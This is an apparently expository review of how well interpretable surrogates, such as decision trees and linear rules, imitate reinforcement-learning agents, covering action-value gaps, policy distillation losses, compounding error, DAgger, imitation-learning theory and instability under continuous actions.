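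How much harm they do depends on how common such states are. Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a gap between 0 and *t* is at most *c t*^ζ, for some constants *c* and ζ. He measures this share over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. A larger ζ means fewer near-ties. Flips that cost anything can then occur in at most a share *c*(2ε)^ζ of these states, and each costs at most 2ε. Multiplying the two and adding up over time gives

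$$\text{loss} \le 2^{1+\zeta}\, c\, C\, \varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$$

The factor C is a discounted sum, over future steps, of how much more often some other policy could visit a state than the optimal policy does. It is at least 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, which makes ζ = 1 and *c* = 0.1, and C has its smallest possible value, 100. The loss is then at most 40 for an error of 1 and at most 0.4 for an error of 0.1. Singh and Yee's bound gives 200 and 20 for the same errors. If every nonzero gap is at least 2ε, the loss is zero.

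Farahmand illustrates the effect with a chain of 500 states and a discount factor of 0.95. He used value iteration, which improves an estimate of Q\* round by round. The loss shrank roughly as the error raised to the power 1.85, so when the error had fallen by a factor of 100, the loss had fallen by a factor of about 5,000.

For surrogates, the result is limited because it covers only two actions and again measures error against Q\*. If some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The formula above also uses the largest error in any state, whereas regression fidelity is an average. Farahmand's version for averages is weaker because a low average can hide large errors in a few states. For root-mean-square error and ζ = 1, the loss shrinks with the error to the power 4/3 instead of 2.

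*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this idea by proving that, under a similar condition on the gaps, the loss shrinks faster than the error in Q\*, however fast that error shrinks. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) derives exponents of this kind for agents that choose actions with a predictive model, and constructs a one-step problem in which the exponent cannot be improved. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), however, warns that when the best action is only slightly better than the others in many states, Q-estimates that are accurate everywhere may still lead to unstable choices in those states.

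So the theory is compatible both with Farahmand's agents, which played well despite inaccurate values, and with the 2018 study's M5-RT tree, which fit closely but never reached the top of Mountain Car. A typical error of 0.366 is harmless if the relevant gaps between action values are around 5, but it can change the action if they are around 0.1. We can't tell which case applies from the error alone.

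### Identical networks, three losses

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, ran the most direct test of whether squared error is at fault. They trained deep Q-networks on Atari games and let them play with 5% random moves, recording the screen images and the Q-values of all actions. They then trained new networks on these records. The new networks had exactly the same architecture as the agents, so unlike a small tree, they could in principle have copied the agents perfectly. Only the training loss differed:

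- Squared error, on the Q-values of all actions.
- Negative log-likelihood, which rewards the surrogate for giving a high probability to the agent's best action and ignores the rest.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Rusu and colleagues turned the agent's Q-values into action probabilities and trained the surrogate to match them.

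The test games started from positions that professional human players had reached, so that the networks could not succeed by memorizing move sequences. The table shows each surrogate's score as a percentage of the agent's.

| Game | Squared error | Log-likelihood | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
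| Q\*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

Rusu and colleagues report that training did reduce the squared error. They attribute the poor scores to small differences between Q-values, which determine the action but get little weight in the loss. They argue that such differences are common in Atari games because the agent acts about 15 times a second and rewards can be rare.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the game. Training with squared error left the surrogate's score two thirds below the agent's on Breakout but made almost no difference on Freeway. Rusu and colleagues do not explain the contrast, though they mention elsewhere that the Freeway and Pong agents were virtually optimal, which leaves little room to score higher. The comparison covers only four games and has no error bars, so the order of the losses is more convincing than the exact percentages.

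In the Q\*bert row, all three surrogates outscored the agent, and the one trained with squared error came closest to the agent's score, so a higher percentage in this row is not evidence of a more faithful copy. Rusu and colleagues did not report how often the surrogates chose the agent's actions.

### Why a low temperature helps

To turn Q-values into probabilities, Rusu and colleagues used the softmax function with a temperature τ:

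$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Adding the same number to every Q-value multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The action probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between Q-values, not on the overall value of the state.

The temperature sets how large a difference between outputs must be to produce clearly different probabilities. When researchers distill image classifiers, they usually raise it, because a classifier's output is so concentrated on one answer that the other probabilities carry little information. Q-values need a lower temperature because the gaps between them are small. With two actions and Seaquest's average gap of 0.04, a temperature of 1 gives the better action a probability of only 51%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives it 98%. At 0.01, a gap of 0.001 still gives only 52%, so confusing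 actions that are practically equal adds almost nothing to the surrogate's loss. Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best.

Log-likelihood also ignores the overall value of the state, but it treats every choice as equally clear. The surrogate must learn a preference of a millionth of a point as firmly as a decisive one. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this can amplify the noise in the agent's own learning, which may be why KL divergence did better in all four games.

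The surrogate's outputs went through a softmax without the low temperature. To match the agent's probabilities exactly, they would have to equal the agent's Q-values times 100, plus any number that is the same for every action in a state. A surrogate that did this would have a very low R² against the agent's Q-values.

Later research mostly followed this approach. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared the many variants then in use and described distillation as training one agent to match another's action probabilities.

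### Small trees and differences between values

The choice of target matters even more when the surrogate is small. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares decision trees fitted to the agent's Q-values with trees of the same size fitted to its actions. The ranges below cover all six size limits tested, from 1 to 63 nodes.

| Task | Agent's return | Trees fitted to Q-values | Trees fitted to actions |
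|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 9.3 to 26.4 | 70.4 to 190.8 |
| Mountain Car | −63.2 | −200 | −118.3 to −95.0 |
| Acrobot | −102.0 | −500 | −93.6 to −82.4 |

At every size, the trees fitted to Q-values got the lowest possible return in Mountain Car and Acrobot. This is probably because, as suggested above for M5-RT, the splits that most reduce squared error separate good states from bad ones, not good actions from bad ones. But Li and colleagues found that trees fitted to Q-values did about as well as trees fitted to actions in two other environments. They scored 181.8 against 187.7 in a commercial fighting game and 14.7 against 15.4 in a driving simulator, and both differences are small compared with the spread of the results.

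One could still use Q-values by fitting the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze this option for learned reward functions, which score actions in a given context. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a learnable part and an arbitrary part that depends only on the context. Fitting differences in reward between actions in the same context cancels the arbitrary part, whereas fitting the rewards directly forces the model to compromise between the two parts.

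Fitting differences does not always produce better decisions. For linear models, Lee and colleagues show that it removes a bias but can increase the variance of the estimates, so direct regression can do better when the part of the value that depends only on context is small or easy for the model to represent. Noise in the observed rewards contributes to that variance. A surrogate is trained on exact network outputs, which lack this noise, so fitting differences may work better there, but Lee and colleagues did not test surrogates of agents.

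### The same problem in other predictions

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested world models, which predict the next state rather than the value of an action. They kept the total error nearly constant and varied which parts of the state contained it. The task was to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Twelve numbers described the state, but six were irrelevant to the task, such as a color and the position of a wandering object. A model with noise only in the irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a model with noise mainly in the relevant ones, although their total errors differed by only 1%.

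Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Errors on the relevant numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the player or the key in the wrong cell, much as a Q-value error does no harm until it exceeds half the gap. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since the planner used only the relevant numbers to judge a position, and Wang, Fan and Huang knew in advance which numbers were relevant. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, they got a negative result.

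A high-fidelity surrogate can also be much less accurate than the original model when the task involves no actions. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines the linearity score of a neural network as the R² between the network's predictions and those of the linear model that best imitates them. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, so the linear surrogate seemed to capture the network well. But against the actual costs, the surrogate had an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs.

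Some of this loss was unavoidable because no linear model can beat the best linear fit to the same data. A linear surrogate therefore cannot keep any of the network's advantage over that fit, however high its linearity score. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same data, the drop would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error was a linear function of the inputs, which a well-trained network would normally have removed. The way the surrogate was fitted, or the particular test data, may explain part of the drop.

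Eshbaugh also trained networks on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both on that range and on the highest incomes, which the networks had not seen. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's on the middle range but 0.086 smaller on the highest incomes, because the network had become unreliable there and the surrogate did better by not following it exactly.

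## Why do small mistakes grow once the surrogate is in control?

When a surrogate fitted to the agent's own play makes a wrong move, it can end up somewhere the agent would have avoided. It has little or no data there, so it is more likely to make another wrong move. This growth of mistakes over a rollout is called compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Later work found that the growth can be much slower if the surrogate can represent the agent exactly, but interpretable surrogates usually can't.

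### The quadratic bound

The bound concerns behavior cloning, which means fitting a policy by supervised learning to recorded states and actions of the agent. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Let e be the surrogate's error rate, the share of the agent's states in which it would choose a different action, averaged over the T steps. The bound then follows in three steps:

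1. Start the agent and the surrogate in the same state and give them the same luck. They visit the same states until they first choose differently, so the first disagreement always happens in a state that the agent visits.
2. At each step of the agent's rollout, the chance of a disagreement is e on average. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most the sum of these chances, eT.
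3. A rollout without a disagreement loses nothing. A rollout with one loses at most T, the largest possible return.

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le eT \times T = eT^2$$

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 point on every step, and the surrogate has a 1% chance of going wrong on each step for as long as it is on the agent's path. If mistakes are permanent, the step with the mistake and all later steps earn nothing. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The expected loss is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that a mistake has already happened:

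$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the surrogate instead undoes each mistake immediately and loses only the point for that step, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

| Steps | Rollouts without a mistake | Loss if mistakes are permanent | Loss if mistakes are undone at once | eT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
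| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

When mistakes are permanent, going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the loss by about 70, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 24, because by then most of the reward is already gone. The loss grows almost quadratically only while eT is well below 1. Once eT reaches 1, the bound is at least as large as the total reward, so it no longer limits the loss. To lose only 1 point in 100 steps, a surrogate whose mistakes are permanent would have to agree with the agent in about 99.98% of states.

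No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time from the previous item. The model is wrong with probability e when the previous item is correct. When it has to rely on its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

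$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes instead of 1. It fits a sequence with two possible values per item, where one mistake makes every later item wrong until another mistake flips the values back.

The bound also assumes that e is measured on the agent's ordinary play, which is often untrue. Dahlin and colleagues balanced their cart-pole data between the two actions, and Liu and colleagues used a record of the agent's training. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this problem in which an agent walks through four rooms and some rooms are over-represented in the data, as if cameras had recorded at different rates. A surrogate can have a low error rate on such data and a high one on the agent's real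 path, so even the chance of a first mistake is unknown.

### Recoverability

Whether a mistake is permanent depends partly on the task. Ross and colleagues describe this with u, the most that a single wrong action can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. In terms of the agent's true values, u is the largest difference V(s) − Q(s, a) over all actions and all states the surrogate can reach. A task is recoverable if u is small compared with T.

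The performance difference lemma then gives another bound. In its sum over the surrogate's states, each term is zero if the surrogate chooses the agent's action and at most u if it doesn't. If e′ is the surrogate's error rate on *its own* states, then

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le u\,T\,e'$$

With u = 1, e′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the loss is at most 1 point.

Behavior cloning makes e small, but not e′. A small u means the agent could recover from a mistake, but the surrogate may not have learned how. Suppose each wrong action loses only 1 point, but the surrogate gets every action wrong after its first mistake because its training data included no such states. It then loses the same 37 points as if the mistake had been permanent.

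Ross and colleagues saw this in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Their agent was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action. Their surrogate was four linear classifiers, one for each button, which worked from a description of the screen. The agent always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings of its play contained no examples of how to get away from one. The surrogate often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, and training it on more recordings of the agent did not help.

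### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to show the surrogate what the agent would do in the states that the surrogate reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm for this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the agent playing and fit a first surrogate to its actions.
2. Let the surrogate play and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of those states.
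4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data, and fit a new surrogate to the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

In step 3 the agent only labels the states. The surrogate's actions determine which states the rollout visits, so its mistakes lead it to the states where it needs the agent's labels. The agent can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, when the surrogate is so poor that it would mostly visit states that a better version will never reach.

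Querying a human expert in this way takes a lot of work, but a researcher who has the agent's network can easily query it in any state. However, the method requires an environment in which the surrogate can safely fail.

In the Mario game, DAgger's surrogates eventually learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. They went slightly farther when the agent took half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on (3,030) than when the surrogate played alone from the second round (2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that the surrogate playing alone collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

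They also fitted a linear rule to a human player's steering in a kart-racing game, on a track with no barriers. With ordinary behavior cloning, extra laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model read each word letter by letter, and its previous prediction was only a small part of its input, so a mistake could have only a limited effect on later predictions.

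The guarantee for DAgger is that after enough rounds, on the order of uT, at least one of the surrogates satisfies

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any surrogate of the chosen form could achieve on the states from all N rounds combined. For a fixed u, the loss grows linearly with task length instead of quadratically.

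The bound is little better than the one for behavior cloning if u is close to T. In cart-pole, for example, a push at the wrong moment can lose 390 of 500 points. With u = 390, the bound is 195,000 times the error rate, compared with 250,000 times for behavior cloning. The bound is this large partly because u is the worst case over all reachable states, so one dangerous state is enough to make u large even if the surrogate almost never goes there.

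The guarantee is also useless if ε_N is large. This can happen with a small surrogate, which may be unable to fit the data from all rounds because they cover many more situations than the agent's own play. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point), which a linear rule can have but a decision tree generally doesn't. Even so, Bastani and colleagues adapted the method for trees, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language models that act over many steps.

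### Behavior cloning without quadratic growth

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behavior cloning can avoid quadratic growth under three conditions:

- The surrogate is fitted with log loss. If it gives probability p to an action that the agent took, the penalty is log(1/p).
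- Some surrogate of the chosen form matches the agent exactly. Theorists call this realizability.
- The surrogate shares its parameters across time steps, so it doesn't learn a separate rule for each step.

Adding up the log penalties over a rollout gives the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of the agent's whole sequence of actions. Minimizing log loss therefore picks the surrogate that makes the recorded rollouts, *as wholes*, most probable. Foster and colleagues measure the result with the squared Hellinger distance between the surrogate's and the agent's distributions over trajectories:

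$$D^2 = \sum_{o}\left(\sqrt{P_{\text{surrogate}}(o)} - \sqrt{P_{\text{agent}}(o)}\right)^2$$

The sum runs over all possible trajectories o. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. For a deterministic agent, and total rewards between 0 and R, Foster and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le 4R\,D^2$$

Two surrogates that each disagree with the agent in 1% of its states in a 100-step task show why this avoids a factor of T. The first makes exactly one mistake in every rollout. The second matches the agent in 99 rollouts out of 100 and is wrong at every step of the remaining one. If mistakes are permanent, the first surrogate may lose a large part of its reward in every rollout, while the second loses 1 point on average. The older argument adds up the per-step error rate over 100 steps, so it has to cover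 the worse surrogate. The Hellinger distance compares whole trajectories, so it distinguishes the two surrogates.

The chance that the surrogate and the agent disagree at least once in a rollout is the same whichever is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. A researcher can therefore estimate this chance from the agent's rollouts alone, without having to decide which states to average over.

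The remaining question is how fast data can reduce this chance, and the simplest case shows why T does not matter. Suppose that the agent is deterministic and that there are M possible surrogates, also deterministic, one of which matches the agent. A surrogate that gives probability zero to even one recorded action has infinite log loss and drops out. If a surrogate disagrees with the agent somewhere in a share ρ of rollouts, it survives n recorded rollouts with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−ρn). The chance that any surrogate this bad survives is at most M exp(−ρn). To push that below a small number δ, we need

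$$\rho \ge \frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}$$

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving surrogate disagrees with the agent in at most about log(M/δ)/n of rollouts. A bad surrogate is more likely to make a mistake in a longer rollout, but that also makes it easier to detect from the data.

Foster and colleagues' general result, which also allows surrogates that act at random, has the same form:

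$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million possible surrogates, a maximum return of 500, 10,000 recorded rollouts and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 7 points. If each step can earn 1 point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task, but if the total reward is fixed, for example at 1 point for success, the length has no effect. For surrogates with continuous parameters, a measure of the family's complexity replaces log M.

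A measured error rate of 1% is still not safe, because mistakes compound. If the environment and the agent are both deterministic, a surrogate that gives the agent's action a probability of 99% at each step has a squared distance from the agent of about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.79 after 100. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, more data will keep reducing the distance, at a rate that does not depend on T.

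If the surrogate has a separate rule for each step, log M grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic growth returns. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) lists this T²/n rate as tight when the surrogate is a table of states and actions. It also states that deterministic agents are harder to imitate when actions are continuous. Agents that choose at random are harder to copy too. Foster and colleagues show that the number of rollouts needed for such agents can grow with T² even if the surrogate has shared parameters, and that querying the agent during the surrogate's own rollouts does not prevent this growth in general.

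For deterministic agents, they also prove that no method, including DAgger, can improve on their rate for every family of surrogates, even when u is only 1. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the agent's first move is very hard to imitate but its second is simple. A surrogate that learns only from recordings has to imitate the first move, whereas one trained with DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn to correct it with the second.

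Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained surrogates with the same architecture as the agent but new random weights, which guarantees realizability. They then varied the length of the task and rescaled the rewards so that the agent's average return stayed constant. The surrogates' loss did not grow significantly with task length in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also need a more complex policy.

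### When no surrogate can match the agent

Interpretable surrogates can easily share parameters, since a decision tree or linear formula normally applies the same rule at every step, and many can also use log loss. But they usually cannot represent the agent exactly. A tree with three splits, for example, is unlikely to reproduce a network with 38,531 parameters in every state. This mismatch, called misspecification, leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

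Foster and colleagues point out that if even the best surrogate of the chosen form disagrees with a deterministic agent in a share e of states, behavior cloning that minimizes disagreements can again lose on the order of RTe, which is eT² when each step earns up to 1 point. They also give a bound without the extra T, but it requires the surrogate to be close to the agent in χ² divergence, a stricter measure. This divergence is infinite if the agent ever follows a trajectory to which the surrogate gives probability zero, which happens whenever a deterministic tree disagrees with the agent even once.

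Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, investigate how much of this damage is avoidable. Their results cover language models as well as agents, because predicting a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is a special case of behavior cloning. They ask for a guarantee of the form

$$D^2(\text{surrogate}) \le C \times D^2(\text{best possible surrogate}) + \text{sampling error}$$

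and study how small C can be. If C is 1, the fitted surrogate is about as good as the best one available. If C grows with T, the method can choose badly in long tasks even when a good surrogate exists.

They prove that C grows at least in proportion to T for log loss. To see how this can happen, suppose that only two surrogates are available for a deterministic agent:

- Surrogate A copies the agent perfectly in 99% of rollouts. In the remaining 1%, which start in an unusual situation, it gives each of the agent's actions a probability of only 10%.
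- Surrogate B gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 99% in every situation.

The average log loss per step is 0.01 × log(10), or 0.023, for A and log(1/0.99), or 0.010, for B. Log loss therefore prefers B, however long the task is. When the surrogates act by drawing from their probabilities, A gets through 99% of rollouts without a mistake at any length. B does so in 90% of 10-step rollouts but only 37% of 100-step rollouts. In terms of D², B is about five times as far from the agent as A after 10 steps and about 40 times after 100. (B would make no mistakes if it always took its most probable action, but the theory compares the policies as fitted.)

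Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that log loss does no worse than a factor of roughly T log W, where W is the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the surrogate's. This result requires an extra step of fitting several surrogates on separate parts of the data and choosing among them. W is infinite if the surrogate can give probability zero to the agent's actions. One remedy is to mix a little of the agent's probability into the surrogate's before taking the logarithm. Someone who has the agent's network can do this because it outputs those probabilities.

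The factor of T itself is harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task in which any method that fits one step at a time has a C proportional to T, even with unlimited data. This includes some interactive methods, such as one that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach. One weakness they note is that the best surrogate's distance from the agent is exponentially small in this construction. They leave open whether other interactive methods can do better.

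A method that scores whole trajectories can avoid the factor. One such method is the ρ-estimator, which compares each surrogate with every rival on complete rollouts and limits how much any one rollout can count. It keeps C constant, but it is impractical for large families of surrogates and easy to compute only for a short list of candidates. When the candidates are all deterministic, it selects the one that reproduces the most recorded rollouts from beginning to end.

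No fast algorithm is likely to do nearly as well in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C much below a power of T, even for a simple family of linear models. This result applies only when the learner sees the agent's actions but not its probabilities. Researchers who fit surrogates often have both.

Applying these results to small trees has a more basic problem. If a tree agrees with a cart-pole agent in 99% of states and its mistakes are independent, it reproduces fewer than 1% of 500-step rollouts in full. The distance D² is then close to its maximum of 2, and none of these guarantees gives a useful bound. Yet the tree may still keep the pole up for the whole episode, since many wrong pushes do not reduce the reward.

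### Theories that aim for return

Viano and colleagues (2026) try to account for this by requiring only that the surrogate earn as much reward as the agent. They assume that the learner can represent the agent's Q-values but perhaps not its policy. Their algorithm, OVI, works through the task one step at a time, without fitting or observing the Q-values. At each step, it collects states the surrogate reaches and queries the agent for its actions there. Among the Q-functions the learner can represent, it then finds the one under which the surrogate falls furthest short of the agent, and adjusts the surrogate to reduce that shortfall. If the surrogate does well under every Q-function the learner can represent, it also does well under the true one, which is assumed to be among them.

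The guarantee does not depend on how complicated the agent's policy is, but the bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of T and increases 16-fold when the permitted loss is halved. In experiments with an agent whose network had a width of 64, OVI earned more reward than behavior cloning, DAgger and a value-based method without interaction. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the agent's. Viano and colleagues did not test decision trees, and a small tree may represent the Q-values no better than it represents the policy.

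Interaction is also provably necessary for this kind of result. If the learner has only recordings and can assume only that its family contains the agent's Q-function, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the agent's policy. One class of value-based methods can fail even with infinite data. A surrogate that earns the agent's return by other means will visit other states, and the recordings contain no information about what to do there.

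Misspecification can also do harm without any compounding. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tasks with a single decision, where one mistake cannot lead to another. It proves that learning from recordings can still fail if the agent rarely produces the answers that the surrogate is able to learn. Suppose an agent nearly always solves a problem by a method too complicated for the surrogate, and one time in a thousand by a simple method that works just as well. The recordings contain almost no examples of the simple method. If the surrogate can try its own answers and check how probable they are under the agent, it can discover that the simple method is acceptable. The paper proves that this works only if the agent's probabilities either reflect the true reward or depart from it only in ways that the surrogate cannot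 copy.

Errors in the recorded actions can make the problem worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if the learner sees only a corrupted version of the agent's policy, the amount of data needed to learn from recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With interaction, the growth is at most polynomial. Such errors are less of a concern for surrogates of neural networks, since a researcher can read the network's output directly.

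Another approach is to let the surrogate stop before its mistakes compound. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies surrogates that act in an environment whose physics may differ from those of the recorded environment. For a deterministic agent, the method collects all the policies that agree with every recorded action, puts one in control, and uses a few of the others as validators. The surrogate stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. To choose the validators, the method needs recordings of the states the agent visits in the new environment, but not of its actions there.

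Goel and colleagues prove that the surrogate will then rarely stop in the original environment and will lose little in the new one before it stops. If the total possible loss is fixed and the surrogate uses the same parameters at every step, neither guarantee depends on task length. When no available policy matches the agent, there may be none that agrees with all the data, so a modified version penalizes disagreement instead of forbidding it. Its guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows. An interpretable surrogate could stop by returning control to the agent, though a tree that often disagrees with its validators would not stay in control for long.

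## Does the problem get worse when actions are continuous?

The problem can get much worse. When an action is a real number, such as a force or a steering angle, a surrogate almost never matches the agent exactly. In some systems the resulting deviations grow exponentially with the length of the task, not just quadratically.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show why counting disagreements stops being useful. They consider policies that turn a number between 0 and 1 into an action that changes no faster than the number does. From n noise-free examples, a surrogate can learn any such policy with an error of about 1/n. But in the worst case, however large n is, its action still differs from the agent's in all but a negligible share of states. The error rate e is then 1, and the bounds in the previous section guarantee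 nothing. The outcome depends instead on whether a small deviation shrinks or grows over the following steps.

### Why the slope matters

Take a system whose state is a single number x. The action u changes it according to

$$x' = 1.2x + u$$

Without any action, a deviation from 0 grows by 20% per step. The agent applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so any deviation halves at every step.

Suppose a surrogate chooses u = −0.7x + 0.01, so its action is always off by 0.01. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.01, then 0.015, then 0.0175, and eventually settles at 0.02.

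Now suppose the surrogate is a single leaf of a regression tree that always outputs 0.01. At the agent's resting state, x = 0, its error is also exactly 0.01. But the state now follows x′ = 1.2x + 0.01, and after t steps it has reached

$$x_t = 0.05\,(1.2^t - 1)$$

That is about 1.9 after 20 steps and about 455 after 50, if nothing corrects it.

The two surrogates differ in slope, which is how much the action changes when the state changes. The table shows other slopes, each with an error of 0.01 at x = 0.

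| Slope of the surrogate | Deviation multiplied per step by | State after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 (the agent's) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0 (constant leaf) | 1.2 | 455 |
| −2.5 | −1.3 | −2,165 |

Any slope between −2.2 and −0.2 keeps the system stable, so the surrogate doesn't have to match the agent's slope closely. But if the agent spends nearly all its time at x = 0, you can't tell from a fidelity score whether the surrogate's slope is in that range. An ordinary regression tree has no slope within its leaves. A linear model tree fits a slope in each leaf, but it can only estimate that slope well if the training states vary enough.

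### Trees that chatter

A whole tree does better than a single leaf because a growing deviation eventually crosses into another leaf. Suppose the tree outputs 0.01 when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −0.14 (the agent's action at 0.2) when x is between 0.1 and 0.3. Starting from 0, x climbs to 0.13 in seven steps. The next leaf then pushes it back to 0.015, and x keeps moving between about −0.02 and 0.13 while the action jumps between the two values. Narrower leaves would make the swings smaller but would not remove them.

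The pendulum tree of Al-Tamari and Kadour, which switches rapidly between opposite forces, shows a similar pattern. The tree closely matches the agent on recorded states, but this comparison can't detect the switching. The agent produced those states, so the tree's rounding error at one step doesn't affect the next state in the data.

Al-Tamari and Kadour gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single split could use both, much as a classical controller does. This kept the tree shallow, but the force within each leaf was still constant. They suggest smoothing the output with a filter.

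The size of the swings is unclear. Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole moves between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but they also give 0.209 radians as the angle at which an episode fails. These figures can't both be right if the tree completed all 50 episodes without failing. The evidence for rapid switching comes from a separate plot of the forces and doesn't depend on these angles.

On harder tasks, trees with constant leaves can lose a lot of reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and most of its trees performed about as well as their agents. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated running and walking robots, the trees earned much less reward than the agents. The paper suggests that the trees had too few leaves. The lack of slopes within the leaves may be part of the same problem.

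The kind of formula also matters. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) compares surrogates of a controller that steers a concentration to a target value. The total deviation from the target was 89% higher than the original controller's with linear decision trees, 32% higher with a sparse regression formula, and 1.9% higher with trees that contain nonlinear formulas.

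### An exponential lower bound

The system in the example is unstable without control, so it may seem unsurprising that a bad surrogate fails there. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential growth can also occur in a system that damps deviations on its own. Their definition of stability compares two runs of the same system, with states x and x̃ and actions u and ũ. For some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1, it requires

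$$\|x_{t+1} - \tilde{x}_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - \tilde{x}_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - \tilde{u}_k\|$$

The effect of any difference, in the starting state or in an action, therefore fades exponentially.

The theorem assumes that:

- The system is stable in this sense both on its own and with the agent in control.
- The system and the agent are deterministic and smooth.
- The learner has n recorded rollouts of the agent, but doesn't know the system's equations and can't experiment with it.
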